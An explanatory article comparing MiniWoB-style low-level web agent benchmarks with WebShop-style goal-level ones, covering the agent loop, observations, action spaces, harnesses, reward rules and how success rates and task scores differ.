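# Low-level and high-level web agent benchmarks: MiniWoB-style action tasks and WebShop-style goal tasks compared

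## What is a web agent, and how is one tested?

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them in a loop until it finishes a task. It uses a browser as a person does, pressing buttons, filling in forms and following links. In current systems, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses each action, and ordinary software carries it out. Typical uses would be tedious tasks such as filling in administrative forms or comparing prices across shops.

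Researchers compare web agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. One family, usually called low-level, began with MiniWoB in 2017 and consists of short interactions that the instruction spells out, such as clicking a button with a particular name. Another family, usually called high-level, includes WebShop, from 2022. Its instructions state an outcome, such as buying a product that fits a description, and the agent has to find the steps. Agents have often scored far better on low-level benchmarks than on high-level ones.

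### One turn of the loop

An agent might be given an online shop's page for a kettle, with a title, a price, a photograph and an Add to Cart button, and told to put the kettle in the cart. Software around the model first converts the page into a form the model can take as input. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of working copies of ordinary websites, puts a number in front of every element, so the button might appear as 1582 followed by the words Add to Cart.

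The model replies with a line of text containing the command "click" and the number 1582. The software parses that line and clicks the button in the browser. The shop's code adds the kettle to the cart and redraws the page, perhaps with a small 1 beside the cart icon. The software then converts the new page and sends it to the model with a record of its earlier steps for the next turn. A competent agent stops if the 1 is there.

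An agent's action can also fail. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, software that runs many web benchmarks through one interface, and shows an agent trying to click Google's search button while the menu of suggested searches covers it. The click fails, the page doesn't change, and the error message is added to the model's next input so that it can try another way. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the agent issues exactly one action per step and likewise gets an error message if it clicks an element that doesn't exist or writes something that isn't a permitted action.

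A little notation makes one feature of the loop easier to see. Let $s_t$ be the full state of the website at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation (whatever the agent sees of that state) and $a_t$ the action. The agent picks $a_t$ from the instruction, $o_t$ and its history of observations and actions. The website then moves to

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

where $T$ is just the website's own code. The agent never sees $s_t$ itself. The kettle page doesn't show whether a cheaper kettle sits two pages further on, and an agent that needs to find out has to go there, look, and remember the first price when it comes back. Researchers call a problem of this shape a partially observable Markov decision process.

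### What the agent sees and what it may do

Web agents observe pages in a few standard formats. One is the Document Object Model, or DOM, which a browser builds from a page's code when it loads the page. MDN Web Docs' *Document Object Model (DOM)* page describes it as a logical tree. Each button, link and text field has a place in the tree. The DOM is thorough but very long. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that the raw version exceeds a million tokens for some pages (language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words).

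Browsers also use the DOM to build an accessibility tree for screen readers and other assistive software. According to MDN Web Docs' *Accessibility tree* entry, objects in the tree have properties such as a name and a role. A link with the text "Read more", for example, has "Read more" as its name. Zhou and colleagues describe the tree as the subset of DOM elements that matter for displaying the page's contents. It's much more compact than the DOM, though it too can exceed 100,000 tokens.

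A screenshot is an image of the page, and it shows what both trees leave out: colours, pictures, and which element covers which. In *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model on MiniWoB++, the enlarged version of MiniWoB, with and without screenshots. Success rose from 88.7% with page code alone to 94.2% with screenshots added. Most of that gain probably didn't come from what the screenshots showed, because replacing them with random images still gave 92.2%. But on a task about picking out shades of a colour, screenshots raised success from 5% to 100%.

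An agent's action space is the set of actions it may take. In WebArena, these include clicking, hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, switching tabs and going to an address. The agent can identify an element by its screen coordinates or by its number, and if it uses numbers, it chooses the target from a list. Grounding means turning an intended step, such as "open the second result", into the right action on the right element.

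Actions also differ in how much each one does, which we can call the action level. Searching a shop with a mouse and keyboard requires clicking the search box, typing the query and pressing a button, while WebShop combines these steps into a single search action.

The harness is the software around the model, which feeds it observations, carries out its actions and applies limits. Many small choices in the harness's design affect the result. GenericAgent, the default harness that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used, shows the model its own earlier reasoning and allows it four attempts to produce a reply the harness can parse before the task counts as failed. The harness also determines what to cut from pages that are too long for the model's input.

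A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with results from November 2026, the best agents, GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's coding harness Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded on 62.3% of tasks. The best set-ups with the GenericAgent harness reached 30.3%. The models also differ between these set-ups, so the harness may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough that a score is hard to interpret if the harness isn't reported.

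### What a benchmark has to supply

A web benchmark needs six things: pages, instructions, an observation format, a set of permitted actions, a checker that determines whether the agent succeeded, and limits on how long the agent may try.

A test can use small pages written for the purpose, as in MiniWoB, a simulated shop, as in WebShop, full copies of real sites, as in WebArena, or the live web. Live sites are the most realistic but the hardest to score fairly, because they change their layouts without notice and many block robots. Copies avoid these problems, but someone has to restore them between agents. Otherwise, if one agent edits a user's profile, the edit stays there for the next agent.

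A BrowserGym task is defined by two short pieces of code. The first opens the starting page and returns the instruction. The second is the checker, which runs after every action, inspects the browser and the agent's messages, and returns a reward along with a signal for whether the task is over. How informative a score is depends on the checker. The developers' toy example opens Google and asks in which year Einstein was born, and its checker looks for "1879" in the agent's reply. That checker would pass an agent that answered from memory without using the page, or one that replied "certainly not 1879". Real checkers are more careful, and those in WebArena often inspect the website's database to see whether, for instance, an order exists.

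An episode is one attempt at one task, from the start page to success, failure or the limit. The reward is the number the checker returns for the episode, which in most benchmarks is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. WebShop also gives partial rewards between 0 and 1, but counts an episode as a success only if the reward is exactly 1. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed, and it is somewhat noisy because the number of episodes is finite. In 2024 Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet through 625 MiniWoB episodes and measured a success rate of 69.8%, with a standard error of 1.8 points, so another agent that scored two points higher on the same test might have been no better.

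A benchmark's step limit is a good indication of the kind of task it contains. BrowserGym suggests a maximum of 10 steps for MiniWoB, 30 for WebArena and 50 for the second level of WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on a business platform. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) capped WebShop episodes at 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.7 steps per episode on MiniWoB and 33.8 on second-level WorkArena.

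### Where the two families came from

MiniWoB came out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. By 2017, simulated games had driven much of the progress in this branch of AI. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) argued that games lacked the open-ended realism of tasks built on things people had made for their own use, and proposed the web instead. Their agents used "low-level keyboard and mouse actions". To make tasks on real websites repeatable, they stored the web traffic and replayed it offline. MiniWoB, the part of this work that lasted, is a collection of small self-contained pages, each of which tests the agent on a widget or a short interaction. Its successor, MiniWoB++, has more than 100 such pages, listed on the Farama Foundation's website.

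Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop* to connect the words that language models handle to things outside text, which is grounding in its broader sense. They found that existing test environments either lacked realistic language or needed too much human labour to expand. An online shop avoids both problems because product pages are full of natural text and a program can check purchases automatically. WebShop simulates a shop with 1.18 million real products and includes 12,087 instructions written by crowdworkers.

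The terms "low-level" and "high-level" were used for actions before they were used for benchmarks. Yao and colleagues criticised MiniWoB for its low-level clicks and keystrokes and its lack of long-range decisions across several pages. They called their own search and choose actions high-level. A year later, Zhou and colleagues used "high-level" for instructions. They told the people writing WebArena's tasks to avoid requests like "click the science subreddit" and instead write ones like "post a greeting message on science subreddit". *Synapse* (2023) also used the term for the goals in Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites that come without step-by-step instructions.

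*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024), a benchmark for finding out why agents fail, divides web agent benchmarks into two groups. Tests of lower-level tasks, such as MiniWoB and MiniWoB++, give the agent a simple goal that takes few steps, while tests of high-level tasks give it an overarching goal that takes many actions. This distinction was still in use in 2026. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes MiniWoB as an environment for low-level web interaction, and *SGR-Bench* (2026) separates MiniWoB++'s synthetic interactions from WebShop's goal-directed shopping.

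The labels "low-level" and "high-level" cover two different properties, the action level and the goal level. The goal level is how much of the route to the outcome the instruction leaves the agent to work out. The two can differ, as in WebArena, which combines low-level actions such as single clicks with high-level goals.

The two families set goals at different levels. In one MiniWoB++ task, the instruction is "Find Gisele's email and forward it to Siana, please". This takes several clicks, but the instruction specifies the message, the operation and the recipient. A WebShop instruction describes a long, natural-looking clip-in hair extension for under 20 dollars. The agent has to decide which words to search for, which results to open and when to stop looking.

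### The puzzle

In 2023, the same method produced very different results on the two kinds of benchmark. Furuta and colleagues' model succeeded in 94.2% of its episodes on 56 MiniWoB++ tasks, while humans succeeded in 93.5%, though over a wider set of 104 tasks. When they applied the same training recipe to WebShop, the model succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 59.6% for human experts. Some of this difference may be due to the amount of training data, which was about 401,000 demonstration episodes for MiniWoB++ and only 840 for WebShop.

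But unequal practice can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 showed a similar contrast without any such training. It reached 94.0% on MiniWoB++ with a handful of examples and a prompting method called RCI, while the best GPT-4 agent that Zhou and colleagues tried on WebArena reached 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for people.

The weak scores have since improved, but unevenly. *TAPO* (2026) reports 77.9% on WebShop for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on WebShop itself, well above the human expert score from 2022. Models without that training do much worse. *Depth Before Breadth* lists 23.7% for GPT-4o and 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports that the newer Gemini 3 Pro, run through BrowserGym, scored 74.7% on all 125 MiniWoB task types, 51.2% on WebArena and 41.6%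 on multi-step office tasks.

Li and Waldo point out that clicking an item when the instruction says to click it is different from clicking it as one step in a long sequence. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the difference in performance is so large. Furuta and colleagues report 100% success on the MiniWoB++ tasks for clicking a link, choosing an option and entering text, and 96% on the one for using a search engine. A WebShop purchase consists almost entirely of these actions, yet the same method failed at it more than half the time.

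## How does a MiniWoB task work?

A MiniWoB task is a single web page, 160 pixels wide and 210 pixels tall, with an instruction of about one sentence and a few things to click, drag or type into. The page's own code generates the instruction, draws the buttons and checks the result, so the task needs only a browser to run. Shi and colleagues made these pages as one part of World of Bits, their 2017 platform for web agents. The platform also had tasks that ran on stored copies of real websites. Some used airlines' flight search forms, and others were questions that crowdworkers wrote and demonstrated how to answer with a mouse and keyboard.

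### How a page generates and checks a task

*Creating a Custom Environment*, a guide from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the suite, includes a small sample page. When an episode starts, a function on the page draws a random whole number from 2 to 5. If it draws 4, the instruction becomes "Click Hello 4 times, then click Submit." The function then creates a Hello button, a Submit button and a counter. When the agent clicks Submit, the page compares the number of Hello clicks with the target and ends the episode. If the numbers match, the reward is 1 minus a deduction for time. Otherwise, it is -1.

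The random numbers are generated from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Two agents that start from the same seed should face the same page, but the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page marks 25 of the suite's 128 tasks as not fully repeatable, because of things like animations and differences in how browsers measure fonts. Researchers average results over several seeds per task. *SeeClick* (2024), which trained a model to operate interfaces, used 50.

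One template can produce a huge number of instances. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) report over 1.9 billion for the flight-booking task, book-flight. They collected 2.4 million human demonstrations across 104 tasks, which would cover only about 0.13% of the book-flight instances even if each demonstration were of a different one. So an agent can't pass by memorising answers. But the instances are less varied than their number might imply, because the template mostly changes the airports, dates and flights while the form stays the same.

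### An easy task and a hard one

In the easy task click-test-2, the agent has to click one of two buttons. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observation Space* page, every observation has four parts: the instruction, a set of fields extracted from it, a screenshot, and a list of the visible page elements. Each element comes with a number, its text, position, size, colours and a few other properties.

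In one instance, the instruction is "Click button ONE." and the only field is the target, ONE. Of the five elements in the list, 1 to 3 are the page body and two containers, 4 is a button with the text ONE, and 5 is a button with the text TWO. The agent matches the target to element 4 and clicks it. The page's code then ends the episode and sets the reward, so the task takes one action. The related task click-button puts the target in a form with other widgets, where clicking anything other than a button does no harm.

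Book-flight takes much longer. One instruction asks for the cheapest one-way flight from Anvik, Alaska, to New York on December 23, 2016, and the page breaks it into four fields: the criterion, the date and the two airports. The agent has to search for flights and then book the right one. A successful episode goes roughly as follows.

| Step | What the agent observes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty form with fields for the airports and date, and a Search button | Type "Anvik, AK" into the From field |
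| 2 | A list of matching airports | Click the Anvik entry |
| 3 | The form with the first airport in place | Type "NYC" into the To field |
| 4 | A new list of matching airports | Click the New York entry |
| 5 | The form with both airports in place | Click the date field |
| 6 | A calendar | Click 23, after moving to December if another month is open |
| 7 | The completed form | Click Search |
| 8 | A list of flights with prices | Book the flight with the lowest price |

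The task takes eight actions if nothing goes wrong, which leaves only two spare under BrowserGym's suggested 10-step limit. Most of the steps copy a value from the instruction into the right place. Only the last step requires a comparison, an easy one, though other instances ask for the shortest flight instead of the cheapest. The task is hard because a mistake in step 2 has no visible penalty. The reward stays at 0 until the agent books something, and the agent then learns only whether the whole episode succeeded.

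### What the agent may do

The Farama Foundation's *Action Space* page lists 14 types of action, including doing nothing. Seven take place at given screen coordinates: moving the mouse, clicking, double-clicking, pressing the button down, releasing it, and scrolling up or down. Dragging an object therefore takes two actions, a press at one point and a release at another. The agent can also click an element by its number, press a key or key combination, type free text, or type the value of one of the instruction's fields. The other two actions combine clicking an element with typing into it.

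Researchers usually allow only some of these actions, and the choice changes what the test measures. An agent that clicks an element by its number doesn't have to aim, and the click works even if the element isn't visible. Humphreys and colleagues wanted an agent that used a computer as people do, so they gave it a mouse that could move to 51 positions along each axis, roughly every three or four pixels on a page this small. They also tried a version that acted on numbered elements, but it couldn't drag, highlight text or click on a particular spot in a drawing.

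The shortcut for typing a field also helps considerably, because the agent picks from a short list instead of composing text. When Humphreys and colleagues removed it, the agent still filled in forms by highlighting the words in the instruction and dragging them into the text box, which it had learned from human demonstrations.

Most current tests of language models run MiniWoB through BrowserGym or something like it. In the version described on the *MiniWoB* page of the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit that runs benchmarks, the model receives an accessibility tree and a screenshot and issues one action at a time. It can click on either a numbered element or a point on the screen.

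### The reward and the clock

The Farama Foundation's *Reward* page gives the scoring rule. The reward is 0 during the episode and somewhere between -1 and 1 at the end, and the original version scales any positive reward by the time remaining. If $r$ is the score for the answer itself, $t$ the time the agent took and $T$ the time limit, the final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r\,(1 - t/T) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

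In the button example, the agent clicks ONE after about two seconds and receives about 0.8, which implies a limit of ten seconds, since $1 \times (1 - 2/10) = 0.8$. Clicking after six seconds would give 0.4.

Some tasks also give credit for partly correct answers. The Farama Foundation's *click-checkboxes* page describes a task in which each correct box scores 1, each incorrect box scores -1, and the reward is the average. If an agent gets five of six boxes right, the average is $(5 - 1)/6$, or about 0.67. If it finishes two seconds into a ten-second timer, the original rule reduces that to 0.53. A fully correct answer after six seconds would get 0.4, so a fast answer with a mistake can score higher than a slow correct one.

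The clock is a particular problem for language models, which can take several seconds to reply. On a ten-second timer, a model that needed three seconds per action could get at most 0.7 for a single click, and would run out of time during its fourth action even if every choice was correct. Faster hardware would raise its score without making it better at using a web page. Even for faster agents, the timing depends partly on the machine. Humphreys and colleagues point out that when programs compete for a computer's resources, lag can affect what an agent sees after an action. They didn't discount human or agent scores by time.

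Most published work now uses plain success or failure. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) turned off all partial rewards and reported success rates. If successful episodes score 1 and all others score -1, a success rate of $p$ gives an average reward of $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. An average reward of 0.88 therefore corresponds to a 94% success rate, so results reported in either form can be compared.

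"Success" has more than one definition. The Farama Foundation's binary option gives -1 to anything short of a full answer, while EvalScope counts any positive reward as success. Under EvalScope's rule as written, an agent that got five of the six checkboxes right would pass.

When the time limit is removed, only the step limit stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. *SeeClick* allowed 30 actions. Humphreys and colleagues allowed 300, but their agent had to use actions to move the mouse, so the two limits aren't comparable.

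Some tasks depend on timing even when the reward doesn't. In simon-says, buttons light up in a random sequence and the agent has to repeat it. Humphreys and colleagues' agent looked at the page only about twice a second, often missed a button, and scored nothing. In moving-items, where the targets disappear, the agent did much better than the human participants, probably because network delays slowed their controls. The Farama Foundation's *Environments List* lists both tasks as excluded because the agent has to wait for events. For six other tasks, such as book-flight, it offers versions without animations or delays.

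### What MiniWoB++ added

Liu and colleagues introduced MiniWoB++ in 2018 alongside a new training method. The method was meant for tasks like book-flight, where an agent learning by trial and error almost never succeeds by accident and so rarely gets a reward to learn from. The usual remedy was behavioural cloning, which first trains the agent to copy human demonstrations. With few demonstrations, though, agents tended to learn the particular examples instead of the task.

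Workflow-guided exploration uses demonstrations only to narrow down what the agent tries. From a demonstration of forwarding an email, a program extracts possible workflows, such as clicking an email title, clicking Forward, typing an address and clicking Send, without specifying which email or address. An exploring agent picks a workflow and then chooses at random among the actions that fit each step. Some workflows are too specific to one example ("click something near the text Bob") and others are too loose ("click any container"), so the agent gradually learns which ones tend to succeed. Successful episodes are stored and used to train a separate neural network, which can respond to what is on the page. Only this network is used at test time.

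On the original MiniWoB, this method had much higher success rates than Shi and colleagues' agent, with 3 to 10 demonstrations per task instead of about 200. Liu and colleagues then built the new tasks to test layouts that change between episodes, instructions in varied wording, and longer sequences of actions, which the originals didn't cover. Below are their success rates on some of the new tasks (marked with a plus sign) and the older tasks they came from. "Steps" is the maximum number of steps a perfect agent would need.

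| Task | What the agent must do | Steps | Cloning, then trial and error | Workflow-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click-checkboxes | Tick up to 6 boxes | 7 | 98% | 100% |
| click-checkboxes-large+ | Tick 5 to 12 boxes | 13 | 0% | 84% |
| click-checkboxes-soft+ | Tick boxes from synonyms of their labels | 7 | 51% | 94% |
| multi-ordering+ | Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5% | 100% |
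| email-inbox | Carry out an operation on an email | 4 | 43% | 99% |
| email-inbox-nl+ | The same, with varied wording | 4 | 28% | 93% |
| social-media | Act on one post | 2 | 15% | 100% |
| social-media-some+ | Act on a given number of matching posts | 12 | 2% | 42% |
| social-media-all+ | Act on every matching post | 12 | 1% | 0% |

Longer tasks lowered success the most. The workflow-guided agent handled synonyms and new phrasings with little loss, but its success rate fell from 100% when it had to act on a single post to 0% when it had to act on all matching posts, although the buttons are the same. The agents trained by cloning made more basic mistakes. They often clicked Submit before ticking all the boxes, probably because every demonstration included that click while the boxes varied, and they sometimes ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

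Annotators produced the varied wording by paraphrasing instructions. For example, "Forward Bob's message to Alice" might become "Email Alice the email I got from Bob". Liu and colleagues then replaced the names with blanks to make new templates. These are closer to how people write than the original instructions, but each still gives every detail the agent needs.

### From 80 tasks to 125

The public version of MiniWoB had 80 tasks when Liu and colleagues did this work. They used the 40 that an agent could complete by clicking elements and typing text from the instruction. Many of the others required specialised reasoning, such as finding the angle between two lines or solving an equation.

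The Farama Foundation's list now has 133 entries. It includes 77 original tasks (the other three have probably moved to the excluded group), 12 additions from MiniWoB++, 12 easier versions meant for debugging and the six versions without delays. Another 18 were meant as a hidden test set that the public couldn't originally download. The remaining entries are three flight search tasks on copies of airline sites and five tasks that require waiting. Without those eight, the list has 125 entries, the number that BrowserGym runs.

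The 125 tasks cover fewer than 125 different skills because they include the 18 debugging and no-delay versions. Papers often test on different subsets. EvalScope's full schedule runs each task with five seeds, for 625 episodes in total.

### What a task isolates and what it leaves out

Humphreys and colleagues divide the work of a useful computer assistant into understanding what a person wants and turning a stated goal into actions on a device. MiniWoB tests the second. Scripts generate its instructions, and code gives each one a single definition of a correct result. When an agent fails click-test-2, grounding is almost the only possible cause, because the instruction names the target and the page contains almost nothing else. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether an agent can operate a date picker.

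The pages also have far fewer elements than real ones. Liu and colleagues counted about 10 to 50 on a typical MiniWoB page and over 200 on the mobile flight search page of Alaska Airlines. They estimated that an agent acting at random on the Alaska page had less than a $10^{-20}$ chance of any positive reward. Their method did well there, with an average reward of 0.97 after a single demonstration, but it had trained on that same page.

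The DOM of a MiniWoB page is also unusually informative. In the text-transform task, the agent has to type out distorted text like the kind websites use to block robots, but the DOM contains the same text. It also contains the shapes in drawings. Humphreys and colleagues' agent lost 75% of its performance without the DOM and much less without the screenshot. The researchers noted that other computer tasks wouldn't offer such a convenient description of the screen.

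Everything in a task happens on one page, including the results of a flight search, so an agent rarely has to remember anything from elsewhere. The instructions are usually clear, but Humphreys and colleagues found that some tasks had slightly ambiguous goals that people needed practice to understand. A few tasks, such as winning a game of tic-tac-toe, specify only the outcome, and the agent has to choose the moves.

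The suite includes a task called search-engine. In one instance, the agent has to enter "Cheree", press Search, and find and click the fifth result. The agent only has to type, page through the results and count, because the instruction gives both the query and the position of the right result. It doesn't have to choose a search term or judge the results.

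## How does a WebShop task work?

A WebShop task also starts at a search box. The instruction describes a product, usually in a sentence or two, and sets a maximum price, but it doesn't give the query or the position of the right result. The agent has to search a simulated shop for a product that fits, pick options such as size and colour, and buy it. The purchase ends the episode, and a program then scores the product bought.

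### The shop and its instructions

Yao and colleagues stocked WebShop with 1,181,436 products from Amazon's US site, in fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Each product has a title, a price, descriptive text averaging about 263 words, and sometimes a choice of options. Real sellers wrote the text, so abbreviations and option names aren't standardized.

Crowdworkers wrote WebShop's instructions as requests to an imaginary shopping assistant, each based on one product. The worker saw the product's title, category, options and attributes, which are short descriptive tags. The request had to mention at least one attribute and one option without copying the title, and the worker ticked a box for each attribute mentioned. The 12,087 instructions average 15.9 words. The agent sees only the worker's sentence, while the scoring program uses the underlying list of attributes and options.

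The software adds the price limit, which is always above the price of the product the worker saw. According to *ExpeL* (2023), which tested a way for agents to learn from experience, the original code draws item prices and price limits at random from a range, so the same purchase could pass the price check in one run and fail it in the next. *ExpeL* replaced the random draws with averages, and *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to fix failed agent runs, made them repeatable with a seed.

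The size of the shop also varies. The code that Yao and colleagues released loads 1,000 products by default. *Repairs for Whom?* used the first 100,000, which come with 1,021 of the human-written instructions. A smaller shop has fewer similar but wrong products to confuse the agent, but also fewer products that fit the instruction, so scores from shops of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

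### Pages and actions

The shop has four types of page.

| Page | What it contains | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A search bar | Search for a text query |
| Results | Products with their prices | Open a product, change page, go back to search |
| Item | One product's title, price and options | Choose an option, open the details, go back, buy |
| Item detail | A longer description or overview | Return to the item, go back to search |

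The agent has only two kinds of action, search[...] with any text in the brackets and choose[...] with the label of a button. It can search only on the search page and choose only on the other pages. The released code uses click[...] for the second action, so both names appear in the literature.

These actions leave out most of what MiniWoB tests, because the agent clicks a button by naming it. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023), which trained a model to use a mouse and keyboard, had to translate WebShop's actions into clicks and typing, and many pages were too tall to fit on the screen.

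The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how often the query's words occur in them, with more weight for rare words and an adjustment for text length. BM25 matches only words, so a search for "good in the rain" won't favour a shoe whose listing just says "waterproof". The same query always returns the same 50 products, on five pages of ten.

Copying the instruction into the search bar is a poor way to find the product it describes. When Yao and colleagues did this, the product the worker had described was on the first page of results nearly a third of the time. More than half the time, it wasn't among the 50 results.

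### What people see and what models see

People use WebShop in HTML mode, which looks like an ordinary shopping site with pictures and runs in a browser. Models use simple mode, which reduces each page to its text and marks the buttons. *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a thesis by one of WebShop's developers, reproduces a results page in simple mode. The page begins with the instruction, about a small folding desk, and a Back to Search button. These are followed by "Page 1 (Total results: 50)", a Next button, and the products, each with its title as a button and its price underneath.

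Yao and colleagues therefore compared people and models on slightly different interfaces. Pages are easy to convert to simple mode, though, and the researchers later converted live Amazon and eBay pages to test their agents there.

Models lose little by not seeing the pictures, because the scoring program uses only text. Under their guidelines, human participants were not to judge a match by the product's photograph. Socks that look blue don't count as blue unless the text or the options include the colour. In Yao and colleagues' tests, an agent without access to images scored almost the same as one with access.

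WebShop shows the instruction on every page, so an agent can't forget the goal, although it can forget what it has already seen. The original site also displays the reward on a page. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that includes a modified WebShop, removes both the repeated instruction and the reward display. Its agents get the instruction once, in the prompt, and have to report a confirmation code after buying.

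### From search to purchase

In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the task is to buy white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide, 66 inches high and easy to install. A human participant bought a suitable product in eight actions.

| Step | Page | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Search for "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades" |
| 2 | Results | Open a shade from CALYX |
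| 3 | Item | Go back to search |
| 4 | Search | Search for "66 x 66 blackout shades" |
| 5 | Results | Open a shade from Milin |
| 6 | Item | Choose the size 66"w x 66"h |
| 7 | Item | Choose "cordless bottom up-blackout-white" |
| 8 | Item | Buy |

The second search is the important step. Sellers tend to write "w", "h" and the inch mark instead of "width", "height" and "inches", so the first query contained several words that don't appear in the right listings. The site gives no hint of this, so the participant had to work it out from the poor results. In step 7, the participant also had to recognise that a label mostly about the shade's mechanism was the one for white.

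One of Yao and colleagues' trained agents attempted the same task in three actions. It searched for a width of 65 inches instead of 66, opened a product and bought it without choosing any options. Its reward was 0.2.

In another example, the instruction is for a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 by 20 inches, in a colour called "gingko light". The participant searched once, opened a cover, read its description and overview, and looked at other products before returning to the first cover. They chose the size and an option labelled "nudes (gingko light)", then bought it. This took 17 actions and earned full reward.

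That episode would exceed the 15-step limit that *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) and *Depth Before Breadth* both use. It would also be awkward in some harnesses, such as the one in *Repairs for Whom?*, where the model receives up to 6,000 characters of the current page but only the first 300 of each earlier one. To compare two products properly, the model would have to note the details as it went or reopen a page.

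Most episodes are simpler than either example. Yao and colleagues' human experts averaged 1.4 searches and looked at 1.9 products per episode, and they searched only once in about three-quarters of episodes. Their episodes ranged in length from 4 to 114 page states.

### How the program scores a purchase

Suppose the list behind the instruction has $A$ attributes and $B$ options, and there is a price limit. The product the agent buys has $a$ of those attributes, and the agent has chosen $b$ of those options. Let $c$ be 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

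$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{a + b + c}{A + B + 1}$$

The fraction is the share of the requirements that the purchase meets. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$, between 0 and 1, measures whether the purchase is the right kind of product.

Yao and colleagues give the example of someone who wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The requirements behind this instruction are two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour black and blue), and the price limit. Each of these four requirements is worth a quarter of the reward. Some possible purchases would score as follows.

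| Purchase | Attributes | Option | Price | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A waterproof, soft-soled sneaker in black and blue for 80 dollars | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same sneaker in red | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A waterproof sneaker with hard soles, in red, for 80 dollars | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A fully matching sneaker for 95 dollars | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A different kind of product that meets all four requirements | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

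The reward includes a type factor, $r_{\text{type}}$, because very different products can share attributes. Butter and plant-based meat might both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. The program compares the nouns in the purchased product's title with those in the title of the product the worker saw. The factor is 0 if there is no overlap and 0.1 if the overlap score is above 0 but below 0.1. It multiplies the rest of the reward, so buying the wrong kind of product sharply lowers the total. One participant asked to find a lead-free jar candle bought a birthday candle and earned 0.03, which is consistent with one match out of three and a type factor of 0.1.

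The type factor can also be 0.5, but the published rule for this value is probably a misprint. As written, it would halve the reward when the titles overlap well and both product categories match. In *webshop state reward pairs*, a public collection of logged WebShop purchases, a USB drive that meets these conditions has a type factor of 1. A bag of popcorn bought for an instruction about popcorn salt has a factor of 0.5. Its title overlaps only slightly with the target's, and neither category check passed.

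### Task score and success rate

Researchers summarise these rewards as a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and a success rate, which is the percentage of tasks that earn a reward of exactly 1. A nearly right purchase therefore does not count as a success.

Task score and success rate can differ widely. An agent that always bought the right sneaker in the wrong colour would have a task score of 75 and a success rate of 0%. An agent that bought exactly the right product in 75 out of 100 episodes and scored zero in the other 25 would also have a task score of 75, but its success rate would be 75%.

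A high enough task score does guarantee some successes. If $S$ is the average reward, $p$ the success rate and $m$ the highest reward an unsuccessful episode can earn, then $S \le p + (1-p)m$, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{S - m}{1 - m}$$

When every instruction has four requirements, $m$ is 0.75. An average reward of 0.9 then means a success rate of at least 60%, but an average of 0.75 is possible with no successes. With longer instructions, the same average guarantees a lower success rate, because meeting nine out of ten requirements still gives a reward of 0.9.

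The success rate is the better measure of whether an agent can shop, since most people would return shoes in the wrong colour. The task score is more useful when successes are rare. *Repairs for Whom?* switched its main measure from success to reward after only 7% of runs in a trial earned full reward, which would have left little to compare. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Yao and colleagues added reinforcement learning to an agent trained on human demonstrations, its task score rose by 2.5 points but its success rate fell slightly.

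For WebShop, *From Pixels to UI Actions* reports only the task score, while *Depth Before Breadth* reports success rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two measures are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 100.

### Hidden attributes and substitute products

The agent never sees the attribute list. Yao and colleagues made it by extracting two-word phrases from titles and descriptions and ranking them with TF-IDF, which is high for phrases common in one text but rare elsewhere. They reviewed the top 200 phrases in each category by hand and kept those that described a product specifically. They kept "dry skin" because a cream can be good for dry skin, but dropped "oz ml" as meaningless and "hair color" as too vague. This left 670 attributes, and the average product has about three.

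The program gives full reward for any product that satisfies the list and has a similar enough title, even if it isn't the one the worker had in mind. This is reasonable, since many red shirts satisfy a request for a red shirt. But the reward doesn't measure whether the person asking would be happy with the purchase. In *webshop state reward pairs*, an instruction for a black long-sleeved sweatshirt in size 3XL led to the purchase of a hoodie printed with basketball facts, and the reward was 1.

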